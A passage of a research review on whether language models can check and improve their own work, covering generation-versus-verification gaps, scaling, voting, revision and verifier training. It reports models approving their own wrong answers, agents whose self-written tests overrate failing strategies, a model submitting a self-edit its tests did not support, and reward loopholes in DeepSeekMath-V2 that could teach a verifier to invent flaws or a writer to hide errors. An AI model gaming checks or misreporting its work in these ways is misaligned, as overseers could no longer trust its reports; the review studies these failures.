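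A commenter on his essay argued that most practical problems lie outside NP. For example, no one can write down a formula that is true only of the refrigerator that best serves a buyer's long-term interests. Similarly, if 100 people each make one part of a product and it fails on launch, the person who made one connector may have no way of knowing, even afterwards, whether that part caused the failure. Another commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator is an undefined problem rather than a computationally hard one, so no amount of computing power would solve it.

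Wentworth and Leike are partly answering different questions. Wentworth's examples show that checking is often hard, while Leike claims that it is easier than producing. A shopper who misses a flaw in a refrigerator, for example, would almost certainly build a worse one. For a supervisor who has to trust the result, however, the number of errors that get through matters more than whether producing it would have been even harder.

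Self-critique differs from the situations they discuss, because the checker is no less expert than the author, although it shares the author's blind spots.

### Taste, and models that write better than they judge

Most people can tell good prose from bad but can't write good prose themselves. Davidson and colleagues point out that language models may similarly prefer a stronger model's output to their own, even when they can't match it. This preference is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that favoured long, polished text might show it too. Aesthetic tasks also have no answer key, so any measured gap between judging and producing is only as meaningful as the ratings used to measure it.

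In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported what looks like the opposite pattern. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response, and in the other it chose the right response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse than them at choosing. Both models did so on seven.

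GPT-4's ability to pick the right summary of an article depended on the alternatives. It scored 100% when they were about something else entirely, but 19% when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both conditions.

West and colleagues, however, are comparing models with people. They predict that a model will understand less than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. In their tests with images, where separate systems drew the pictures and judged them, accuracy was higher for choosing than for drawing, though still below people's. The paradox therefore shows that a model's fluent writing is a poor guide to how well it can check, although human readers treat fluency as a sign of that ability. It does not show that checking is harder than producing for a model.

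In a second set of tests, closer to self-critique, the models wrote passages and then answered questions about them. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. Human readers made fewer such errors about the models' passages. West and colleagues assumed that people would do even better on their own passages, but did not test this. Both models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

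### Facts: no gain from filtering

People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. Checking may likewise be easier for models, since verifying a fact takes a single choice between true and false, while stating it requires a whole sequence of correct tokens. Song and colleagues expected otherwise, reasoning that a model that has learned a fact should be able to state it, and one that hasn't will not be able to check it either.

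One test used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers, and 21 models with accuracies between 6% and 46%. Each model sampled 128 answers per question and scored them by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". Across two ways of setting the cut-off score, the gap in accuracy between the answers a model preferred and its average answer was never above 0.8 percentage points. The gap was often negative, falling to −2.3 points in one case.

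The Natural Questions result is consistent across models, but it comes from only one kind of check, a one-word verdict. In school maths, some medium-sized models gained nothing from that check but did gain when they wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Song and colleagues did not report results for checks with written reasoning on Natural Questions.

### Facts: recognition comes first

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because nobody knows how often a given real fact appeared in a commercial model's training data. They wrote ten sentences expressing each invented fact and trained eight models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The training material contained only these statements. In the tests,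 the models had to name the cure (generation) or judge whether a proposed cure was right (verification).

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For a time, their accuracy was well above chance at verifying facts but close to zero at stating them. This gap mostly closed with more training, sooner in the larger models, although the smallest Phi model still had some of it at the end. The error in predicting the next token, the usual measure of training progress, fell steadily and did not show when the gap appeared or closed.

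Next, they trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off much higher, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

In the third experiment, the researchers changed the answer for each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both the old and the new. Nothing in the training sentences had said that the old answer was now wrong. A model that accepts both versions can't use self-critique to find out-of-date statements in its own work.

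The wrong statements described in the appendix may make verification look easier than it is, because they link an invented name to a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model can reject that claim from what it already knows about malaria. Choosing between two invented cures for the same invented disease would be a harder test of whether it had learned the fact.

### Reconciling the two results

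Davidson and colleagues propose that a fact passes through three stages as a model sees it more often. At first the model can neither verify nor state the fact, then it can only verify it, and finally it can do both. They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap between verifying and stating the facts in Natural Questions because those facts are common enough to have reached the final stage.

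That can't be the whole explanation, since the models got more than half of the questions wrong. More likely, the two groups measured different things. Davidson and colleagues subtract generation accuracy from verification accuracy, and they supply the answers to be verified. Song and colleagues count only what a model gains by choosing among its own answers. Filtering answers this way gains nothing if the model can recognise the right answer but never produces it, because all its answers are wrong. It also gains little if the model knows the fact well, because nearly all its answers are already right. So both results can be true, because a model may recognise many facts it can't recall and still be unable to improve its factual answers by filtering them.

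Recognition could still be useful in that middle stage, because a model might reject its wrong answers even if it couldn't produce a right one. Neither experiment tested this directly.

### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the stages also occur in large commercial models by asking OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about events from 2002 to 2024. The questions covered closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources report; NBA basketball scores, which fewer report; and winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about after the draw. For each event, the model had to state the result, accept the correct result and reject an altered one.

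The pattern broadly matched the three stages. Models could often verify facts about older events that they couldn't state, and did both well for more recent events. The change came earliest for share prices, and lottery numbers never fully reached the final stage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about such a score and one is right, GPT 5.4, asked about each score separately, would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in about 2%. In the rest, it would accept both or neither.

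The averages for all three subjects show why subtracting one accuracy from the other poorly measures how well a model checks. In the notation used earlier, h corresponds to the rate of rejecting wrong statements and f corresponds to the rate of rejecting right ones. A model that guesses has an h − f of zero.

| Model | States the right answer | Accepts right statements | Rejects wrong statements | Verification minus generation | h − f |
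|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 18 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 20 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 31 | 34 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 28 | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 33 | 25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39 | −22 |

The smallest model, GPT 5.4 nano, has the largest difference between verification and generation, although its verdicts are worse than guessing. It declined to answer many of the questions, particularly about the lottery, and got none right, but it never declined to give a verdict. In both families, the last column shows that smaller models are worse at checking facts, but their ability to state facts falls faster, so the difference is larger.

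Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed how often they stated the right answer, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong. With longer reasoning, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of right statements, up from 71%, and rejected 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%.

The researchers created the wrong statements in these tests by changing share prices by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to ten points. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject, because it assigned those answers enough probability to produce them.

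Davidson and colleagues used the weekly Billboard chart to look for signs that commercial models accept outdated answers. They tested the models on false claims that a song had held a certain position in a certain week, when it had held that position a few weeks earlier or later. The models rejected these claims less often than claims about a random song from the top ten, and did worst when the claim was off by only one week. For GPT 5.4, songs from earlier weeks caused more confusion than songs from later ones, as expected if old answers survive an update. For Gemini 3 Flash, earlier and later songs caused about equal confusion, which looks more like uncertainty about dates.

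## How the advantage changes with model size and strength

In the tests on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, the smaller commercial models were worse at checking than the larger ones from the same company. Larger models may not gain more from checking their own work, however, because they make fewer errors and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Song and colleagues measured the net effect in the 21 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, that they also tested on factual questions.

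All 21 were *base models*, which have had pre-training but no post-training. Song and colleagues chose them because post-training can blur the picture, and for some recent models it already includes a round of self-improvement. The questions came from two sets of maths problems, about 1,300 at school level and 5,000 from competitions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them in three ways:

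- It gave the same kind of one-word verdict as on the factual questions.
- It wrote a justification of up to 50 words, followed by a verdict or a mark out of ten.
- It compared answers in pairs, and the preferred answer in each pair went through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament.

### The relative gap grows but the absolute gap does not

The table gives school maths results for two model families when the software kept only answers that the model had marked at least eight out of ten.

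| Model | Average accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
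| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. If so, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the gap, though that amount differs between model families. Qwen-1.5 7B has a smaller relative gap than the 4B model, although they describe the rise as unbroken.

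The absolute gap shows no such trend. In the Qwen-1.5 family, every model from 4B upwards gained between 1.7 and 2.5 points. Over the same range, the room for improvement fell from 50 points to 25, so similar gains made up a larger share of it.

The trend is still partly real, because gaining two points when a quarter of the answers are wrong takes better judgement than gaining two points when half are wrong. Filtering raised the 4B model's ratio of right to wrong answers from 1.01 to 1.10, or 9%, and the 72B model's from 2.93 to 3.35, or 14%. The larger model therefore seems to check somewhat better, but not nearly enough to produce a larger gain in points. Both percentages understate the models' judgement, because they include questions on which all 128 answers were right or all were wrong.

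The trend also depends on how the model checks. With one-word verdicts, when the software kept the top fifth of answers to each question, the relative gap in the Qwen-1.5 family was 15.8% at 7B, −15.5% at 14B and 18.7% at 72B. The trend may also not apply to the models people actually use. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on post-trained models, they found no trend in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. They found one in Llama-2-Chat, but from only three models.

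### Do the smallest models gain nothing?

Song and colleagues write that small models cannot improve themselves, and that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have a zero or negative gap with nearly every way of checking. Their own results for school maths support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which lost accuracy in six of the eight combinations of method and cut-off. Qwen-2 0.5B gained in seven, by up to 4.6 points, and Llama-2 7B gained in seven and stayed the same in the other.

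Qwen-2 0.5B's largest gain was bigger than any by the 72B model of the same family, partly because the small model had four times as much room to improve. But that gain came from a one-word verdict with a favourable cut-off, and with another cut-off the same model lost 6.6 points. When the three models had to write a justification first, none gained as much as one point. So some very small models have information about which of their answers are right, but they seem unable to use it in a written critique.

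### Sudoku: size was necessary but not sufficient

Size made a bigger difference in Sudoku. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, in which every row, column and quadrant must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them on average, and filtering added 17 percentage points, far more than any model gained in school maths.

Few other models gained anything. Llama-3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2% and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0% to 3.3%. For the base models with 34 billion parameters or fewer, the change was between −1.8 and +0.6 points. Size alone wasn't enough, since Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B both lost accuracy.

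Song and colleagues suspect that models see many worked checks of maths during pre-training but few of Sudoku, so only models with strong general reasoning can check Sudoku solutions. They acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the results. The prompt may also have played a part, because its worked example of a check, as printed in the paper, misreads two of the four rows in the solution it examines. Models that copied the example closely would have checked badly.

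### Stronger checkers face subtler errors

Song and colleagues separated the two effects of size by varying the writer and the checker independently within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the same writer, checkers with more pre-training compute produced larger gaps, while writers with more compute left smaller gaps for the same checker. The gap shrinks partly because a better writer leaves less room for improvement, but *Variation in Verification* found that checkers also catch a smaller share of a stronger writer's errors.

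In self-critique, the same model writes and checks, so both roles scale together and the two effects work against each other. This would explain why the absolute gap stays roughly level. A 2022 OpenAI study (described in the section on oversight) found a similar tension in critiques of summaries. Using a small model to check a large one would be cheaper, but it didn't always produce a gain in these experiments.

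Song and colleagues repeated the process on school maths with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, training each model on the answers it approved and then having it check its new ones. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size, so the larger models could not usefully repeat the process more often. On competition maths, this took four rounds. With one-word verdicts, which they tested on the 7B model, the gap was almost gone after one round.

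The likely cause is that the answers became less varied. After training, the 7B model was more likely to be right when it gave one answer or a few, but less likely to produce even one right answer in many attempts. On some questions it had settled on a wrong answer that the checker had approved. Using the 72B model as a better but still imperfect checker didn't prevent this loss of variety, but using the answer key did.

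### Earlier claims about size

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) linked self-assessment to model size. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on trivia, predicting a missing word, arithmetic, school maths and programming. Each model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. Larger models were generally better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers described steady progress with no threshold, and concluded that verification was improving faster than generation.

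One of the main measures compares a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers it rated above 50%. A model can do well on this measure by recognising which questions are hard, but that does not help it choose between answers to the same question. Adding worked examples to the prompt also changed the results, mainly by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the actual success rates. The examples did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

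In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) reported that models become able to avoid harmful output when told to do so at 22 billion parameters. They tested eight sizes from 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, all trained with human feedback. In one test, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Without further instructions, larger models relied on stereotypes more. When the researchers asked the 175B model to avoid stereotypes and think about how to do so, its bias score fell by 84%.

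This differs from self-critique because the instruction comes before the answer and the model never reviews a draft. It therefore shows that larger models follow such instructions better, but gives little evidence of whether they detect their own bias.

Whether the larger models improved also depends on the measure. In a test of law course admissions, the 175B model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points. With the instruction and the added reasoning, it favoured Black students by 7 points, which is further from equal treatment. Ganguli and colleagues note that some people may want such a correction where the law allows it, and that the model reached equal treatment with a different amount of training.

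Later papers disagree about the threshold and about whether the ability exists at all. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) studied models' behaviour and internal states, and concluded that models are not sensitive to moral differences and cannot use outside feedback effectively.

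### Are the thresholds sharp?

A threshold can look sharper than it is when researchers test only a few sizes. Ganguli and colleagues tested no model between 13B and 22B, and the Sudoku experiment included none between 34B and 70B. Chen and colleagues likewise compared only four sizes when they found that small models made answers worse and larger ones barely changed them.

When a task needs many correct steps, gradual improvement in each step can also look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. To accept a correct 4-by-4 Sudoku, a checker has to judge four rows, four columns and four quadrants without a mistake. If it judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it judges all 12 correctly with probability p¹², which is 7% when p is 0.8, 28% when p is 0.9 and 89% when p is 0.99.

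The way researchers ask for a judgement also matters. *V1*, a method for choosing among a model's own solutions, relies on the finding that models are substantially better at comparing two solutions than at scoring one at a time. Song and colleagues found more mixed results. In school maths, Qwen-1.5 72B gained 6.4 points from the tournament and 2.5 from marks out of ten, but Llama-3.1 70B lost 0.4 points in the tournament and gained up to 6.9 from one-word verdicts. The size at which a model starts to benefit from checking itself therefore depends on the task and the method.

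### Reasoning models leave less to find

The most capable models in these experiments date from 2024, before reasoning models became common. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 newer and older models on nine benchmarks that included maths, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. Their measure of the gain from checking is close to the absolute gap.

Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately overall. But when they checked their own answers, they tended to accept a larger share of the wrong ones, and they gained no more from checking than weaker models did. Older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from checking themselves, whereas the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing.

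Lu and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict the rising trend Song and colleagues found, and suggest that the results differ because the studies tested different generations of models. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues found the trend only in the relative gap. The absolute gap, which is closer to Lu and colleagues' measure, didn't rise with size in the earlier study either.

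They attribute the reasoning models' small gains to the checking these models already do before they answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families. The explanation fits the results, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the older and newer models also differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, a small gain from a separate check is not evidence that a model is bad at noticing errors.

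### Better than average, worse than a vote

A positive gap means only that the answers a model picks are better than its average answer. Like revision, self-checking should also beat a majority vote, which is much harder. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, worked out how good the checker has to be. Suppose that an answer with three votes out of four is right 80% of the time, so its odds are 4 to 1, and that an answer with one vote is right 10% of the time, so its odds are 1 to 9. To justify choosing the less popular answer, the checker's evidence must outweigh the ratio of the two odds:

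P(evidence | right) / P(evidence | wrong) > 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36

The checker must therefore be more than 36 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. A checker can perform well above chance and still fall far short of that ratio.

A November 2026 study tested this with small open models that answered each question four times. At least one of the four answers was right more often than the vote among them was, by 6 points in school maths, 12 in competition maths and 18 on the JEEBench exam questions. When the models checked their own answers, accuracy fell below that of the vote by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points respectively. When a stronger model checked the same answers with the same prompt, accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. The small models approved their own reasoning about ten times as often as the stronger model did.

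The researchers had used the stronger checker to help select some of the questions and kept only those it could answer, which gave it an advantage on them. On the original questions, where it had no such advantage, it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. But the checker was both stronger than the writers and a different model from them, so it is unclear from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

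*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested whether self-checking overtakes the vote as models grow from 1.5B to 7B. Choosing by self-check came closer to the vote in larger models, but mainly because the two agreed more often. When they disagreed and exactly one was right, self-checking was right in 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of school maths cases, from the smallest model to the largest, and in 9.5%, 3.6% and 33.3% of competition maths cases. The study predicts that self-checking will catch up with the vote in larger models but not pass it. There is little evidence for this yet, because the 7B model's self-check and vote disagreed only eight times in school maths and 24 times in competition maths.

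### A cliff with a positive gap

A 2026 study of two commercial models, Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, seems at first to show that self-checking fails in strong models too. Jain gave each model 86 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers, and collected eight answers to each problem. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer for 47 of the problems (54.7%), but when it chose among its own answers it picked a right one for only 36 (41.9%), a difference Jain calls a cliff.

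The study also reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its sampling headroom. This makes it possible to work out a, the average accuracy of its answers:

(41.9 − a) / (54.7 − a) = 0.36, so a ≈ 34.7

The model's choices were therefore about seven points better than its average answer (the positive gap). It missed the other 13 of the 20 points it could have gained (the cliff).

Even the gain of seven points is uncertain with so few problems. Choosing at random would have given about 30 right answers on average, and could have given 36 by luck up to about one time in 20. The other differences are even smaller. A stronger model from another family improved the selection by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems.

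Jain also argues that the cliff widens as models become more capable, because the model that was better at producing answers missed more points. Two models are too few to establish a trend. A model with more room to improve can also miss more points even if it recovers a larger share of those available, so the share is the fairer comparison. Gemini-3.5-flash, the other model, recovered 43%. Neither model was its maker's strongest, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

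### The reviser's size matters more than the critic's

So far, the model has only had to choose among finished answers. In revision, it also has to act on the critique, which appears to depend more on model size than writing the critique does. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used separate models to write a draft, criticise it and revise it. They varied one model at a time from 0.6B to 32B, within the Qwen3 family, and kept the other two at 32B. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the best and worst scores as each model's size changed.

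| Task | Size of writer | Size of critic | Size of reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Making programs faster | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |

The critic's size again mattered least on a fifth task, writing a missing sentence for a story. It also mattered least on all five tasks in a second model family, Gemma 3, although in that family the writer's size mattered more than the reviser's on three tasks.

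One reason is that small critics were often good enough. In one planned schedule, a meeting that had to last 75 minutes lasted only 60, and another began before the person was available. The 32B critic noticed both mistakes. The 0.6B critic noticed only that the first meeting was too short, but its comment was correct. When the researchers graded critiques of logic puzzles by hand, they judged that 70% of the large critic's comments were not misleading, compared with 64% of the small critic's.

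Small revisers, by contrast, often made drafts worse. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised version scored lower than the first draft. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had made a draft worse and the 32B reviser had not. In 41, the small reviser had changed parts that were already right, even though the critique wasn't misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B model ignored. A larger reviser lowers the damage rate, d, and can partly make up for a critic with a high false-alarm rate.

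On the four tasks in the table, even the smallest critic improved scores by 5 to 11 points over revision without a critique. Some of that gain may come from telling the reviser that something is wrong, and a 32B reviser may see mistakes that the critic missed. The results therefore don't show that small models detect errors nearly as well as large ones. Comparing the critiques with generic advice, such as a reminder to check every constraint, would show how much their content contributes.

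### Acting on the evidence

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether models act on clear evidence about their own performance. They asked Qwen3.5 models to improve themselves by directly editing their own parameters, without any training. Each model could test an edit by answering practice problems with and without it, and the software marked the answers.

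| Model | Tests of its own edits | Response to the results | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0 | None | No edit |
| 4B | 17 | Kept adding edits after failures, then withdrew them all | Unchanged |
| 9B | 18 | Submitted an edit its tests did not support | 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first session | 5 | Withdrew an edit that failed | Unchanged |
| 27B, second session | 15 | Kept an edit that its tests favoured | 57.2% to 58.3% |

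The 4B and 9B models could run the tests but made poor use of them. The 9B model tried its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not detect when an edit broke problems it had been getting right. The 27B model changed its approach when an edit failed. In eight later sessions, it withdrew five times and submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. Much of its original problem was that it often repeated itself until it ran out of space, so the gain came at least partly from finishing more answers and may not reflect better reasoning.

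Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The 27B model improved itself, but the evidence for a threshold is weak, because each smaller model had only one session on its own parameters, while the 27B model had many. Most of the 27B model's sessions also had a shorter limit on its answers, which left time for more tests. In the later sessions, the software ran an extra test on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit. Under the smaller models' answer limit, the 27B model made no improvement, though it recognised that its edit had failed.

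The tests for all these models were based on known correct answers. Models of any ability can be badly misled by tests they write themselves. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), AI agents developed strategies for video games such as Pong and Breakout and wrote their own tests of those strategies. In all 35 combinations of model and game with valid tests, the final strategy scored at least 0.70 on the agent's own tests. In the actual games, 15 of the 35 did worse than random play, and six got the lowest possible score at Pong. Stronger models sometimes found better strategies, but their tests were still a poor guide to how well those strategies would work.

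## What training and extra computation add

Larger models do not reliably gain more from checking their own work, so developers have tried training models to check and using more computation for checking.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. (They are a different group from the one behind *The Calibration Floor*.) They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems with known answers. One version of each model earned rewards for right answers, and the other only for correct verdicts on its own answers. A step of the verdict training works like this:

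1. The model answers a batch of problems several times each, and software marks the answers against a key.
2. The software discards unusable answers, and any problem on which every attempt failed. It then picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
3. The model judges each selected answer eight times, and a verdict earns a reward if it matches the mark.
4. The training algorithm makes verdicts with above-average rewards, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely in future.

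The equal numbers in the second step stop the model from collecting most of the rewards by approving everything.

| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training to answer | After training to judge | Maths score, trained to answer | Maths score, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

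Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer does little to improve checking. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the 7B model gained almost as much from learning to answer (4.4 points) as from learning to judge (5.0 points). The models in the table judged another model's solutions, so the results measure checking in general more than self-critique. Lu and colleagues studied verdicts on a model's own answers by comparing Qwen models before and after post-training. The trained models solved many more problems, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves.

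Chen and colleagues also write that self-verification doesn't naturally improve with size. They cite Lu and colleagues for this claim and did not test it, but in their own table the larger models gave more accurate verdicts before training. In Lu and colleagues' study, only the gain from self-checking failed to grow with size, so the claim is right about that gain but wrong about the accuracy of the verdicts.

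Surprisingly, models trained only to judge became about as good at maths as models trained to answer, and the 7B model needed only about a quarter as many tokens. However, training to answer had helped little here. On one set of 500 problems, the 1.5B model's majority vote was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to judge. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, raising the 7B model's average score to 40.3%.

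Training the smallest model to judge made its self-checks more useful. When Chen and colleagues combined its verdicts with a majority vote, accuracy rose on three of four tests and stayed the same on the fourth. Without that training, the verdicts changed the vote's accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 points. The gains were small, and the largest, 3.4 points, came from one more correct answer on 30 problems.

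Detecting an error and correcting it may need different amounts of training. In experiments with artificial maths problems, Ye and colleagues taught a model to detect its errors by adjusting a small number of its parameters. Adjusting so few parameters did not teach it to correct them, even with plenty of examples. Correction required retraining all the parameters, or including mistakes followed by corrections in the pre-training data. Models trained on solutions with mistakes in as many as half the steps still made few mistakes themselves, and they solved more problems than models trained only on perfect solutions.

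### How the reward can go wrong

Software can mark a numerical answer, but another model has to mark a proof written in ordinary language. That model's mistakes then become part of the training.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe such a system, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier then learned to predict these scores, with the reward

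1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right low score earns full marks even if it has invented the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the reward by its grade. The average grade for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier awarded those grades, and the verifier had learned to satisfy it, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

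The model that wrote the proofs had a different fault. When asked to assess its own proof straight after writing it, it tended to call the proof correct, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues trained it to write a proof and then an honest assessment, with the reward

0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the assessment. If m is 1, the rewards are:

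| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof failed than for claiming it is correct. That reward is still much lower than for a good proof, so the model can't do well by writing obviously bad proofs and admitting that they are bad.

All of this depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier misses an error and gives a wrong proof full marks, the writer earns 1.00 for missing the error too, but 0.76 for pointing it out. The training then penalises accurate self-critique and teaches the writer to miss the same errors as the verifier.

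The formula also gives the writer no incentive to express doubt. If the writer estimates a 60% chance that the verifier will give its proof a 1 and a 40% chance of a 0, claiming a 1 earns on average 60% of the reward for self-assessment, while claiming the middle score earns 50%.

### More checks for better proofs

As the writer improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues produced these by using more computation. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every flaw it reported. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survived this vote, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw survived, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely,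 and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with experts' judgments.

Repeated checking works well for errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has a 5% chance of catching an error, independently of the others, all 64 checks will miss it only about 4% of the time. But an error that the verifier never detects will remain after any number of checks. More checks also produce more false alarms. A verifier that wrongly reports an error in a good proof in 1% of checks would pass it 64 times in a row only about half the time.

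For each of the hardest problems, one model wrote 64 proofs and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, producing 512 new proofs per round, and stopped if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human scored 90. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. These results don't show how much of its success came from checking and how much from writing so many proofs.

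### Learning from a better-informed copy

A model that can't find the error in a solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) turn this into a training method in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. One copy of the model criticises an attempt after seeing the reference solution. Another copy, which sees only the attempt, learns to produce the same criticism. The method therefore needs reference solutions only during training, and it never needs human-written critiques.

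The student verifier learns from the better-informed copy's feedback on where the reasoning goes wrong, as well as from its verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan found that this verifier improved results more than an untrained one, or one trained only on verdicts, as computation at test time increased. In a loop of checking and revising, they report, it doubled accuracy on hard maths problems and raised accuracy on scientific reasoning from 1.5% to 21%. Using its feedback to train the model that writes the answers also raised that model's performance 30% above the level at which standard training had stopped helping, even when the model later worked without the verifier.

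The increase from 1.5% came under conditions very favourable to revision. At that accuracy there are about 66 wrong answers for every right one, so revision can make very few correct answers wrong. The better-informed copy may also criticise a valid solution merely because it differs from the reference, and the student could learn to do the same.

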